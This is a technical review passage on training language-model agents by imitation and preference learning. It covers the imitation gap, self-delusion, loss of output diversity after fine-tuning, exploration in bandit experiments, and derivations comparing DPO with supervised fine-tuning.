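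In the experiments, imitation methods, including DAgger, scored −0.59 on this task. DAgger collects the expert's advice on states that the clone reaches, which doesn't help here because the expert keeps recommending the door that only it can identify. Reinforcement learning alone scored 0 because it never found the code. Standard mixtures of imitation and reinforcement learning scored −0.17. Weihs and colleagues' method scored 1. It trains a second policy purely to imitate, then has the agent imitate the expert only in situations where that policy can predict the expert's action, and learn from rewards elsewhere.

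The door task was designed to make imitation fail, so two navigation tasks in simulated buildings are more informative. In one, the agent receives the coordinates of its goal, and imitation succeeded almost as often as reinforcement learning (76.7% against 79.0%). In the other, the agent has to find a given kind of object, such as a television, without being told where it is. Imitation succeeded only 13.6% of the time, against 31.6% for reinforcement learning. The imitation gap would explain this difference if the expert plans its route on a map that includes the object. Still, imitation is often much better than reinforcement learning. In a grid task about getting past walls, imitation scored 0.96 and reinforcement learning scored 0.09.

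Whether a cloned language-model agent fails to explore depends on who the expert was. A person who records demonstrations on a website they use every day will go straight to the right page. A developer who writes trajectories backwards from a known answer may also leave out the search. A stronger language model that works from the same instruction and observations as the clone has no such advantage, except that it may remember facts the clone would have to look up, and then its trajectories will lack the lookups.

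Jarne Ornia, Dyer and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert*, put a value on expert records for a learner that still explores. Their learner uses Thompson sampling, which means choosing each action with the probability that it is the best one, given everything observed so far. Before it starts, it sees the results that an expert obtained in the same environment, though not the actions that produced them. Its regret, the reward it loses over $T$ steps compared with always choosing the best action, satisfies

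$$\mathbb{E}[\text{regret}] \le C\sqrt{T\,\big(H(A^*) - I(A^*; D)\big)}.$$

Here $H(A^*)$ is the learner's initial uncertainty about which action is best, $I(A^*; D)$ is how much the expert's data $D$ reduce it, and $C$ depends on the problem. In the drawer example, the key is equally likely to be in any of four places, so the uncertainty is 2 bits. Demonstrations that show the action would remove both bits if the key always lay in the same drawer, but old demonstrations remove none when the key moves every time, so the agent has to get both bits from the note.

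### When a model takes its own actions as evidence

The drawer task ends after one guess, but in a longer task the clone of a better-informed expert has a further problem. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) calls it self-delusion. In the demonstrations, the expert's actions are good evidence about facts that the clone can't see. If the expert opens drawer 2, the key is in drawer 2. A model trained to predict such records learns this connection and may then treat its own guesses as the same kind of evidence.

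The main numerical example is a multi-armed bandit, a standard test of exploration. The agent repeatedly chooses among five options, called arms, that give rewards at rates it doesn't know, and tries to collect as many rewards as it can. The best arm gives a reward 75% of the time, and each of the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%.

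Suppose a clone of this expert pulls arm 3 and gets no reward. Its belief that arm 3 is the best should fall from 20% to about 8%, because the failure divides the odds by three. But the expert pulls the best arm six times as often as any other, so if the model treats the pull as the expert's, the pull also multiplies the odds by six. Together the two updates double the odds, so the belief rises to 33%, and to 89% after five failures in a row.

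In symbols, let $k$ be the best arm, $a$ the arm that the clone pulls and $r$ the result. The mistaken belief is

$$p(k \mid a, r) \propto p(k)\,p(a \mid k)\,p(r \mid k, a),$$

and the correct one is

$$p(k \mid \text{do}(a), r) \propto p(k)\,p(r \mid k, a).$$

The notation $\text{do}(a)$ marks an action that the agent chose for itself. Such an action provides no evidence about $k$, so the factor $p(a \mid k)$ must be dropped. Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 pulls for each version. The mistaken version settled on a wrong arm in two of its three runs, while the correct one ended up mostly pulling the best arm in all three. These runs are only an illustration, and the arithmetic doesn't depend on them.

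More demonstrations do not fix self-delusion, because the link between the expert's actions and the hidden facts is in the data. Ortega and colleagues' remedy resembles DAgger. The agent acts, and at each step an expert who knows the best arm says what it would have done. The agent trains on those answers and learns Thompson sampling, a good way to explore a bandit. In the drawer task, an agent trained this way would still never read the note, because an expert who knows where the key is never recommends reading it.

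The effect is negligible when observations quickly reveal the hidden facts, as a clear error message might. Small language models do show what looks like this effect. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, gave models from Google's Gemma 2 family records of random play in a ten-armed bandit, with one arm repeated many times at the end. The 2-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent arm up to 96% of the time, regardless of its rewards. The 27-billion-parameter model did so 14% of the time. Schmied and colleagues suspect that supervised pre-training causes this bias and point to a similar copying bias reported in older work on behaviour cloning. If they are right, scale removes most of the bias, at least in a task this simple.

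### Does fine-tuning leave too little variety?

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce actions that the agent tries. Suppose an untuned model reads the note on 20% of its attempts at the drawer task, and cloning reduces this to 0.1%. In a batch of eight attempts, the untuned model has an 83% chance of reading the note at least once. The clone has a 0.8% chance, so it will rarely try the better strategy during later training.

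The numbers are invented, but several groups have measured whether SFT has this kind of effect, mostly on mathematics problems with one correct answer rather than on agents. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on 30,000 worked solutions for ten passes through the data. Success on single attempts kept improving, but success with 4 or 32 attempts peaked much earlier and then fell.

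Fine-tuning can make a model better at solving problems in one attempt but worse when it has many. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 40% of the time, so its pass@1 is 40% and its pass@8 is 98%. If it solves one problem 90% of the time after fine-tuning and never solves the other, its pass@1 rises to 45% but its pass@8 drops to 50%.

When Dang and colleagues continued training with reinforcement learning, the final SFT model improved slowly. Averaging its weights with those of an early SFT checkpoint restored most of the lost pass@k and gave reinforcement learning a better starting point. The effect of SFT on pass@k was milder for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a broad collection of mathematics, science and programming problems, where pass@k rose, but more slowly than pass@1.

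*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) also suggests that the breadth of the data matters. The researchers compared the versions of Olmo 3, an open model family, that its developers released after each stage of training. They sampled 16 outputs for each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the outputs differed in meaning. The table gives the average change at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

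| Version of Olmo 3 | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | only stage | 93% |

The Think version learned from two teacher models, and the Instruct version from a wider mix of sources. Instruct's supervised stage started from the Think model after SFT and recovered a median of 40% of the lost diversity, so SFT can widen a model's range as well as narrow it. DPO then removed much of Instruct's remaining diversity, which counts against the idea that preference training will restore variety.

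Some of the lost diversity was not worth having because it came from wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, 38% of the loss remained on a set of short programming tasks, compared with 83% on a test of following instructions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all the versions solved 94–97% of problems within 16 attempts, although the Think and Instruct versions gave nearly the same answer every time.

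Other measurements also show that standard SFT lowers entropy. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) shows a marked drop after each pass through the data, and *Light-IF* (2025) finds that entropy also drops on prompts outside the training set. *POPE* (2026) reports that entropy stayed low during later reinforcement learning, and that the model solved fewer hard problems than with the paper's own method. In *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026), models with higher pass@32 also reached higher single-attempt success during later reinforcement learning.

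But raising entropy alone does not solve the problem. *Entropy-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning via Adaptive Self-Distillation for Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that a general entropy bonus during SFT made the model less certain of its tokens without improving pass@32. Pass@k is also an incomplete measure of variety. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) points out that it depends only on the total probability a model gives to correct answers, so a model with one way of solving a problem can score as well as a model with ten.

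#### Results that go the other way

Some studies find that SFT adds variety. *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (2025) grouped solutions from 7-billion-parameter models by their reasoning and counted the distinct kinds. SFT increased the number of distinct correct solutions by teaching strategies that the base model lacked. Reinforcement learning reduced the number of distinct incorrect solutions but also removed some correct ones. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found no consistent loss of pass@k, but its comparison covers models trained by reinforcement learning, so it provides little evidence about SFT.

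There is less evidence for agents, and it is more mixed. *InfoAgent* (2025) trained a web-search agent with and without SFT before reinforcement learning. Without SFT, the agent made fewer searches, often repeated the same query, and hardly improved. With SFT, it learned to vary its queries and gained more from the later training. If a model doesn't know how to use a search tool, its behavior has little useful variety for SFT to reduce.

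*Not Every User Says It All* (2026), which studies tool-using agents that talk to simulated users, found that prior SFT had opposite effects on two reinforcement learning methods. GRPO, which scores each attempt against others at the same task, did better without SFT. The paper suggests that SFT narrowed exploration, and that GRPO then reinforced repeated tool calls because it gives every turn of a dialogue the same credit.

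The other method, STAGPO, compares turns that different attempts took from the same situation, and it benefited from SFT. On one benchmark, the share of turns it could compare rose from 30% to 48% during training if the model had first gone through SFT, and fell from 24% to 19% if it had not. An SFT model's attempts overlap more, which reduces exploration but allows more direct comparisons between actions. Whether the overlap is a fault therefore depends partly on the training method used after SFT.

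### How well do language models explore?

Language models explore poorly even before they are trained on agent demonstrations. Schmied and colleagues had three Gemma 2 models play 64 ten-armed bandits for 50 steps each. The smallest model tried only 40% of the arms, and the two larger ones tried 65%. After about ten steps, the models rarely tried new arms and settled on the best one they had found. When they didn't write out their reasoning, all three tried about a quarter of the arms.

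The 27-billion-parameter model explored poorly even though it could usually work out which arm to try. When Schmied and colleagues asked it to write out and follow UCB, a standard exploration algorithm, 87% of its calculations identified the right arm. After a correct calculation, it chose that arm only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it chose the best-scoring arm among those it had already tried. When the researchers made it try every arm once at the start, it performed nearly as well as UCB.

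Reinforcement learning on the bandits' rewards raised the smallest model's coverage by 12% after 30,000 updates, although coverage fell at first. Adding a bonus for trying each new arm raised coverage from 50% to 70%. An agent may therefore need a reward for exploring as well as for succeeding.

Bandits are a very simple test. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) has 20 text games whose rules are hidden and often contrary to common sense. In one, a player gets promoted by stealing a colleague's lunch rather than by working hard. Agents play each game five or ten times. Their weights stay fixed, so they can carry over what they learned only as text. Scores are percentages of a reference score for each game.

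With the same general-purpose agent software, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average peak score among the models, at 80.1. GPT-6 Astra scored 76.2 and GPT-5 Mini 34.0. The best human player in each game averaged 84.3, but this overstates typical human performance because it includes only the top scorer out of 21 to 30 students per game. The average over all participants was 43.6.

Li and colleagues also compared the top three humans with agents built on Claude Opus 5 in the ten games that stay the same on every attempt. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between action sequences from one attempt to the next was 0.66 for the agents and 0.54 for the humans. After a drop in score, the humans set a new personal best on the next attempt in 13 of 39 cases (33%), and the agents in 52 of 238 (22%).

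This is consistent with agents settling too early, and the game logs contain clear examples. In a game about combining gems, one agent concluded from a failed combination that it should never combine gems of that grade, and then repeated its existing plan. But the comparison is weak evidence of a general difference between humans and agents. With only 39 human setbacks, the gap in recovery could easily be chance. One of the six agent designs kept no memory between attempts, which explains some of its repetition. The benchmark also doesn't compare training methods, so it can't show whether cloning contributed to the result.

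### Cloning an expert that explores

If the drawer demonstrations fail because the expert never reads the note, a developer could use an expert who does. A clone of that expert would learn to read the note and then open the drawer named in it, without preference pairs or rewards. This is the main objection to the claim that cloned agents can't explore, and bandit experiments support it.

Schmied and colleagues fine-tuned their smallest model on 32,000 games played by UCB. The clone did about as well as UCB itself, whether or not the training data included written reasoning. UCB works by giving each arm $a$ the value

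$$Q_a + c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_a}},$$

where $Q_a$ is the arm's average reward so far, $N_a$ is the number of times it has been pulled, $t$ is the number of steps so far and $c$ is a constant. The algorithm pulls the arm with the highest value. The second term is a bonus for arms that it knows little about. The bonus grows slowly while an arm is neglected, so UCB never gives up on an arm for good.

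Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared this kind of cloning with reinforcement learning in *When Greedy Wins* (ICLR 2026). They trained Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on 50-step bandits and tested them on 300-step ones. The SFT version learned from 32,000 of UCB's decisions, each with the calculation written out. Three other versions used reinforcement learning, each with a different reward: the bandit's own, a less noisy score based on the true quality of the chosen arm, and a point for choosing the same arm as UCB.

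The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model on five-armed bandits like those in training. The last column shows the number of test runs, out of 64, in which the agent never pulled the best arm again after step 50. The greedy player always pulls the arm with the highest average reward so far.

| Player | Average reward | Best arm pulled | Runs that abandoned the best arm |
|---|---|---|---|
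| Model before bandit training | 0.79 | 63.1% | 0 |
| SFT on UCB's decisions | 1.05 | 81.3% | 4 |
| Reinforcement learning, payouts | 1.01 | 79.8% | 1 |
| Reinforcement learning, arm quality | 1.01 | 81.1% | 2 |
| Reinforcement learning, agreement with UCB | 1.05 | 85.7% | 5 |
| UCB | 1.04 | 80.6% | 2 |
| Greedy player | 1.01 | 71.7% | 16 |

The clone matched its teacher, UCB, on reward. It abandoned the best arm in two more runs, but that difference is too small to mean much. The untrained model never abandoned the best arm but had by far the lowest reward, because it kept trying bad arms for too long.

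The model rewarded for agreeing with UCB was greedier than the clone. In its written reasoning, it had come to use a slightly different formula, with $\log(N_a + 1)$ in place of $\log t$. With the researchers' constant, the UCB bonus for an arm pulled once grows from 0.76 at step 10 to 1.19 at step 300. In the model's version the bonus stays at 0.42, so the model may never return to a good arm whose first reward was low. Supervised training on the full calculation preserved the exploration rule better than reinforcement learning did.

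However, a second clone, trained only on bandits with rewards of 0 or 1, made systematic arithmetic mistakes when rewards could be negative, so it explored badly. The model trained by reinforcement learning to agree with UCB generalized better to other types of bandit.

Cloning works in these experiments because UCB decides from the same history that the clone sees, so there is no imitation gap. UCB's records also include many bad pulls and the resulting rewards. Few real tasks have an expert like this. Nobody has a formula for investigating a customer's complaint, and developers might prefer the most efficient demonstrations, which contain the least searching.

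The choice of demonstrations also seems to matter for tool use. *ASTER* (2026) compared several SFT datasets as preparation for reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks with tools. Two earlier datasets consisted mostly of short trajectories with few tool calls. Models first trained on these datasets did no better after reinforcement learning than a model trained without SFT, and they tended to use the tool only for superficial checks. The paper's own dataset contains many more long trajectories with heavy tool use.

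### Demonstrations or training objective?

When no demonstration includes reading the note, the problem is in the demonstrations. Training on them with a different loss function could not teach the agent that the note is useful. The agent would have to know this from pre-training or learn it by acting.

But suppose 1% of the demonstrators read the note before opening the drawer. The useful behaviour is now in the data, but a perfect clone copies it only 1% of the time, so it succeeds on $0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.25$, or about 26%, of its attempts. Here the objective is at fault, because it rewards the clone for matching how often the experts did something rather than for doing what works. Discarding failed demonstrations would not help, since the experts who skipped the note also succeeded. The difference appears only in the clone's own attempts, where reading the note always works and guessing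 works a quarter of the time.

Self-delusion occurs only when the expert has hidden knowledge and the model trains on the expert's histories alone. The hidden knowledge makes the expert's actions informative, and the model never learns that its own actions are not. If the expert has no hidden knowledge, the problem disappears without any change to the training objective.

The drop in variety is harder to attribute to one cause. The SFT objective always pushes probability towards the recorded action, and repeated passes over the same data push it further, so the objective and the amount of training clearly play a part. But the data matters too, because Olmo 3 lost much more variety with two teachers than with many sources under the same objective. A developer who wants a cloned agent to explore can therefore do a lot by choosing demonstrations in which the demonstrator had to search for the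 answer, and which show several ways of searching.

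## What does a preference update do that a supervised update does not?

A supervised step makes the expert's action more likely at the expense of every alternative, while a preference step makes it more likely relative to one particular alternative. If the rejected actions are random samples from the SFT model, the first DPO step on average points in the same direction as another SFT step. DPO departs from SFT as training continues, when developers choose the rejected actions more deliberately, or when the pairs come from situations that no expert reached. DPO can also make the preferred action less likely, so developers often add an SFT term to the loss.

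### From a reward to a loss on pairs

Suppose the shop's customer has just confirmed they want to return the lamp. The SFT model assigns a probability of 0.5 to refunding the lamp, which is what the clerk did. It assigns 0.4 to refunding both items, a likely mistake, and 0.1 to looking up the order again.

Before DPO, developers usually trained a separate reward model on people's comparisons of answers, then ran reinforcement learning against it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train on the comparisons directly. They start from the same goal as the older method. Let $s$ be everything the agent has seen so far, $a$ an action and $r(s,a)$ its reward. The goal is a policy that earns a high reward without moving too far from the reference policy:

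$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[r(s,a)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own actions, and it is zero when the two policies agree. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalized for diverging from the reference policy.

This problem has an exact solution,

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\,e^{r(s,a)/\beta},$$

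where $Z(s)$, the partition function, makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute $\pi^*$ into the goal, which becomes $\beta \log Z(s) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. Only the second part depends on $\pi$, and it is best when $\pi = \pi^*$. If refunding the lamp has a reward of 1 and the other two calls 0, then with $\beta = 1$ the ideal policy refunds the lamp 73% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$ it does so more than 99.9% of the time.

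Solving the same equation for the reward gives

$$r(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} + \beta \log Z(s).$$

Computing $Z(s)$ would mean adding up over every text the model could write. DPO avoids this by using only differences in reward. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of comparisons, assumes that people prefer $a^+$ to $a^-$ with probability $\sigma(r(s,a^+) - r(s,a^-))$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. Both actions have the same $Z(s)$, so it cancels. Putting the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ and maximising the likelihood of the recorded preferences gives the DPO loss for one pair:

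$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a^+ \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^+ \mid s)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a^- \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^- \mid s)}\right).$$

The expression in the large brackets is the margin. It starts at zero because training starts from the reference policy, and the loss falls as the margin grows.

The Bradley-Terry model was designed for judges who sometimes disagree. In agent training, an automatic check often supplies the labels, and it may mark the same action as better every time. No finite difference in reward then fits the data perfectly, so increasing the difference always lowers the loss, however far the policy has already moved.

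### What cancels when two trajectories start alike

When the loss is applied to whole trajectories, each logarithm in it becomes a sum over the agent's actions. The environment's probabilities cancel, because the same action makes an observation equally likely whether the trained model or the reference model took it.

The actions before the two trajectories diverge drop out too. In the refund pair from the start of the report, the clerk's careful attempt and the agent's hasty one both begin by looking up the order. Writing $\ell$ for the log ratio of an action, the margin is

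$$\beta\left[\ell_{\text{look up}} + \ell_{\text{policy}} + \ell_{\text{ask}} + \ell_{\text{lamp}}\right] - \beta\left[\ell_{\text{look up}} + \ell_{\text{both}}\right],$$

and the look-up disappears. SFT on the clerk's trajectory would train the agent to look up the order, but DPO on this pair gives it no direct training on that action.

After the two trajectories split, their contributions to the update need not cancel, even when both contain the same action, because the histories before that action differ. The update lowers the probability of every action in the failed trajectory from the split onward, including any sensible ones.

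### Why several turns complicate the derivation

The derivation above covers one decision. When an agent makes several decisions, each state has its own $Z(s)$, and *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) argues that these terms no longer cancel. Whether that is right depends on the environment.

Write $V(s) = \beta \log Z(s)$, the value of being in state $s$ under the penalised goal. Suppose the reward $R$ comes at the end. At the last decision, $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ equals $R$ minus the value of the current state. At every earlier decision it equals the expected value of the next state minus the value of the current one. Adding up all $n$ decisions gives

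$$R = V(s_1) + \beta \sum_{j=1}^{n} \log \frac{\pi^*(a_j \mid s_j)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_j \mid s_j)} + \sum_{j=1}^{n-1}\left(V(s_{j+1}) - \mathbb{E}[V(s_{j+1})]\right).$$

The starting value $V(s_1)$ cancels when both trajectories begin from the same instruction. The final sum measures how much better or worse the observations turned out than the agent could have expected. If each action has only one possible result, this sum is zero and the ordinary DPO loss is correct for whole trajectories. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) derives that case by treating each token as a decision. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024) extends the analysis to outside tools and identifies the extra term for random observations. Its agents solve mathematics problems by running code, and the same code gives the same output, so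 their training loss can omit this term.

Customer service is different because the customer's reply depends partly on chance. Suppose the agent asks which item the customer means. Half the time the reply is clear and the new state has a value of 0.9, and half the time it is vague and the value is 0.3. The expected value is 0.6, so luck adds 0.3 when the reply is clear and subtracts 0.3 when it is vague. DPO does not correct for luck, so it attributes the whole difference to the agent's actions. Xiong and colleagues suggest training a second network to estimate the values and using it to correct the margin, but they note that the method then starts to resemble ordinary reinforcement learning.

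#### The DMPO loss

Shi and colleagues take another route with direct multi-turn preference optimisation (DMPO). They penalise changes in how often the agent visits each state-action pair, counting later steps less, rather than changes in the policy at each state. These frequencies form a single distribution, so the whole task has only one partition function. The partition function still doesn't cancel between trajectories of different lengths, because the longer one contains more copies of it, so they divide each trajectory's total by its discounted length.

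The resulting loss looks like DPO with a weight on each action. Counting from $t = 0$, the weight in a trajectory of $T$ actions is

$$\phi(t,T) = \gamma^t\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T-t}}{1-\gamma^T},$$

where $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the discount per step. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and four actions, the weights are 1, 0.71, 0.45 and 0.21. Early actions count most, which may help if a failed trajectory ends in many pointless steps.

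The weights also change which shared actions cancel. A shared first action always has weight 1, so it cancels. A shared second action has weight 0.71 in a four-step trajectory but only 0.47 in a two-step one, so DMPO raises its probability if the longer attempt succeeded and lowers it if the shorter one did, though nothing about the action itself justifies the difference.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that DMPO is an approximation. An agent's state contains its whole history, which limits which visit frequencies a policy can produce, and the ideal ones may not be among them. The table gives their average rewards for Llama-2-7B-Chat after they filtered out failed trajectories with repeated actions or meaningless text. The DPO column gives results for the method Song and colleagues introduced in *Trial and Error*.

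| Test | SFT | DPO | DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 0.631 | 0.698 | 0.701 |
| ScienceWorld, familiar kinds of task | 0.568 | 0.685 | 0.724 |
| ScienceWorld, unfamiliar kinds of task | 0.560 | 0.611 | 0.617 |

Plain DPO already achieved most of the gain over SFT. DMPO's advantage was clearer when the failed trajectories were long and noisy, which made DPO's performance fall quickly. But even with noisy data, DPO scored higher than DMPO on familiar ALFWorld tasks with the same model (0.474 against 0.433). Shi and colleagues infer from the higher rewards that DMPO reduces compounding errors, but an agent that made fewer first mistakes would also score higher.

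### One step on three tool calls

SFT and DPO differ in how they change the logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. An SFT step changes them in proportion to the expert's choice minus the current probabilities, which for the lamp is $(1,0,0) - (0.5, 0.4, 0.1)$. A DPO step that prefers refunding the lamp to refunding both items raises the first option's logit, lowers the second's by the same amount and leaves the third unchanged. The last two rows of the table show the new probabilities if each step raises the lamp's logit by 0.5.

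| | Refund the lamp | Refund both items | Look up the order again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.100 |
| Direction of the SFT step | +0.5 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Direction of the DPO step | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Probability after SFT | 0.697 | 0.227 | 0.076 |
| Probability after DPO | 0.706 | 0.208 | 0.086 |

DPO lowers the mistake slightly more than SFT does, and the harmless look-up slightly less. The two update directions are only 11 degrees apart because SFT also lowers the most likely mistake the most. If the model spread the other 0.5 of probability evenly over ten wrong actions and DPO rejected only one of them, the angle would be 42 degrees.

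Now suppose the rejected action is a random sample from the reference policy instead of a known mistake. Half the time the sample is the lamp refund itself, and comparing an action with itself gives no push. In 40% of cases it is the double refund and the push is $(+1,-1,0)$. In the remaining 10% it is the look-up and the push is $(+1,0,-1)$. The average is

$$0.4\,(+1,-1,0) + 0.1\,(+1,0,-1) = (+0.5,\,-0.4,\,-0.1),$$

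which is exactly the SFT direction.

Chen and Yuille (2026) prove this in general in *Agentic-DPO*. If $q$ is the expert's distribution over actions at a state, the expected first DPO step moves the logits along $\frac{\beta}{2}(q - \pi_{\text{ref}})$, and the SFT step moves them along $q - \pi_{\text{ref}}$. The result assumes that training can change each action's logit independently, and it applies only to the first step, before the policy has moved away from the reference.

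A developer who pairs expert actions with random samples from the SFT model is at first doing more SFT at a lower learning rate. Chen and Yuille instead sample four actions from the current model, discard any that match the expert's decision, and use the most likely of the rest as the rejected action. They prove that this changes the direction of the first step but still moves the policy towards the expert.

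Their loss also includes an SFT term with weight 0.5, and their $\beta$ is only 0.008. In the three-call example, these settings would make the SFT push more than 50 times as strong as the preference push at the start, even before their adjustment for long actions shrinks the preference push further. This makes it harder to credit all of the improvement from such a combination to preferences, although their experiments on single tool calls do compare against SFT alone.

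### How the two methods part

#### The rejected actions

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, work out where DPO ends up if training runs to its optimum. Let $\pi_w$ be the distribution that the chosen responses come from and $\pi_l$ the distribution of the rejected ones. If the two are drawn independently, the final policy is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(a \mid s) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(a \mid s)}{\pi_l(a \mid s)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s).$$

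With $\beta = 1$ and rejected responses from the reference policy, DPO has the same target as SFT, $\pi_w$. A smaller $\beta$ exaggerates the difference between chosen and rejected responses. Suppose experts choose one of two actions 60% of the time and the reference policy chooses each half the time. SFT would learn to choose the experts' preferred action 60% of the time, but DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ would learn to choose it 98% of the time.

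The drawer task shows when the contrast is valuable. In the version where 1% of demonstrators read the note, pairing demonstrations with a perfect clone's samples would teach the clone nothing, because reading is equally common in both. Suppose the developer instead compares the clone's successes with its failures. Guessing usually fails, so 3.9% of the successes involve reading the note, and none of the failures do. SFT on the successes would raise the reading rate to 3.9%. DPO's ideal policy reads the note every time, because the ratio in the formula is infinite.

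Repeated rounds of rejection-sampling fine-tuning could achieve most of the same improvement. If the agent copied its successes perfectly in each round, its success rate would pass 90% after five rounds. Training on failures therefore speeds up learning here, but the agent can also learn the strategy without them.

Pan and colleagues found that the quality of the chosen responses matters more than that of the rejected ones. Performance hardly changed when they varied the rejected responses and kept the chosen ones fixed, but it consistently improved with better chosen responses. They also analysed a simple online version of DPO, in which the chosen responses are fixed and the model generates new rejected ones, and concluded that it essentially reduces to SFT on the chosen responses. This agrees with Chen and Yuille's result.

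#### The strength of later steps

DPO and SFT updates also shrink for different reasons. SFT raises the expert action's logit in proportion to one minus that action's current probability, so the update shrinks as the action becomes likely. The DPO update is weighted by $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, which starts at one half and shrinks as the margin grows. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues found that removing this weight could cause the model to degenerate.

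In the example with three tool calls, suppose DPO continues until the ratio of the lamp refund's probability to the double refund's is 100 times its starting value. The lamp refund's probability is then about 0.97, and the double refund's is below 0.01. At that point, an SFT step would push the lamp refund's logit with only 5% of its original strength, while a DPO step with $\beta = 0.1$ would still have 77% of its original strength. DPO therefore keeps suppressing a mistake long after it has become rare, though a larger $\beta$ makes it stop sooner.

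*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes DPO as a form of SFT whose learning rate adapts to each response and is negative for the rejected one. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) suggests that these negative updates on rejected responses may be part of why DPO generalises better than SFT.

#### The states

Preference pairs can also come from states that the expert never visited. If the agent has already refunded both items, the preferred response could tell the customer about the mistake, while the rejected one closes the conversation. Such pairs would supply the recovery examples whose absence lets errors compound. The benefit comes from collecting data in those states, which DAgger also does, using ordinary supervised training.

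### Fresh samples and pushing down bad responses

In 2024 researchers disagreed about whether preference training needed the current model to generate new responses during training (on-policy sampling), and whether the loss had to directly lower the probability of worse responses (a negative gradient). Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested the two separately in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. Reinforcement learning has both, standard DPO has only the negative gradient, and SFT on a fixed set of good responses has neither.

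Two artificial tasks with known rewards tested whether it helps to train a language model on fresher samples, meaning those from a more recent version of the model. One task rewarded very short responses, which the model rarely wrote at first, and it learned to write them faster with fresher samples. The other rewarded responses close to the dataset's average length of 203 tokens, which the model already tended to write, and fresher samples made little difference. In a larger test with a 1.4-billion-parameter model and a simulated judge of human preferences, fresher samples also led to higher rewards.

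Among methods that used only a fixed dataset, those with a negative gradient generally learned faster. Tajwar and colleagues explain that SFT pushes a model to cover all the good responses in its data, whereas reinforcement learning and some contrastive losses can quickly concentrate it on a few of them. They conclude that on-policy sampling and negative gradients matter most when good responses are rare under the reference policy. This is the case for a clone that almost never reads the note, but a clone that usually does the right thing may gain little from either.

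Later work has narrowed these conclusions. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) compared training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on fresh responses and on existing ones. Fresh responses raised the win rate by 5.7% in mathematics and 7.0% in coding, but lowered it by 2.9% in creative writing and 3.3% in personal recommendations. Agent tasks with a clear test of success look more like mathematics and coding, although none of the four categories involves acting over several turns. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves that fresh sampling can have a large advantage, because each update makes the next batch more informative.

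The case for lowering the probability of bad responses has become less clear. Pan and colleagues' experiments suggest that the quality of the rejected responses often matters little, but this doesn't mean rejected responses can be left out. The drawer task also shows that failures can be very informative when successes alone give only weak evidence of the right strategy.

### When the preferred action becomes less likely

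The DPO loss depends on the two actions' probabilities only through their ratio. Suppose the probability of refunding the lamp falls from 0.5 to 0.3, that of refunding both items falls from 0.4 to 0.03, and that of the unnecessary look-up rises from 0.1 to 0.67. The lamp refund is now ten times as likely as the double refund, up from 1.25 times, so the loss has improved even though the agent is less likely to do the right thing.

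Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. It can't happen in a single small step if every logit moves independently, as in the three-call example. In a real model the same weights affect many logits, so lowering the probability of one response can also lower the probability of a similar one.

Suppose a toy model has one internal number, $h$, that affects the scores of three answers. Raising $h$ by 1 raises the score of "Yes" by 1, lowers "No" by 1 and lowers "Never" by 2. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" raises $h$, because this widens the gap between them. If the probabilities start at 0.6 for "No", 0.3 for "Never" and 0.1 for "Yes", raising $h$ by 1 changes them to 0.41, 0.08 and 0.51. The training makes "No" more likely relative to "Never", but it also makes "Yes" the most likely answer.

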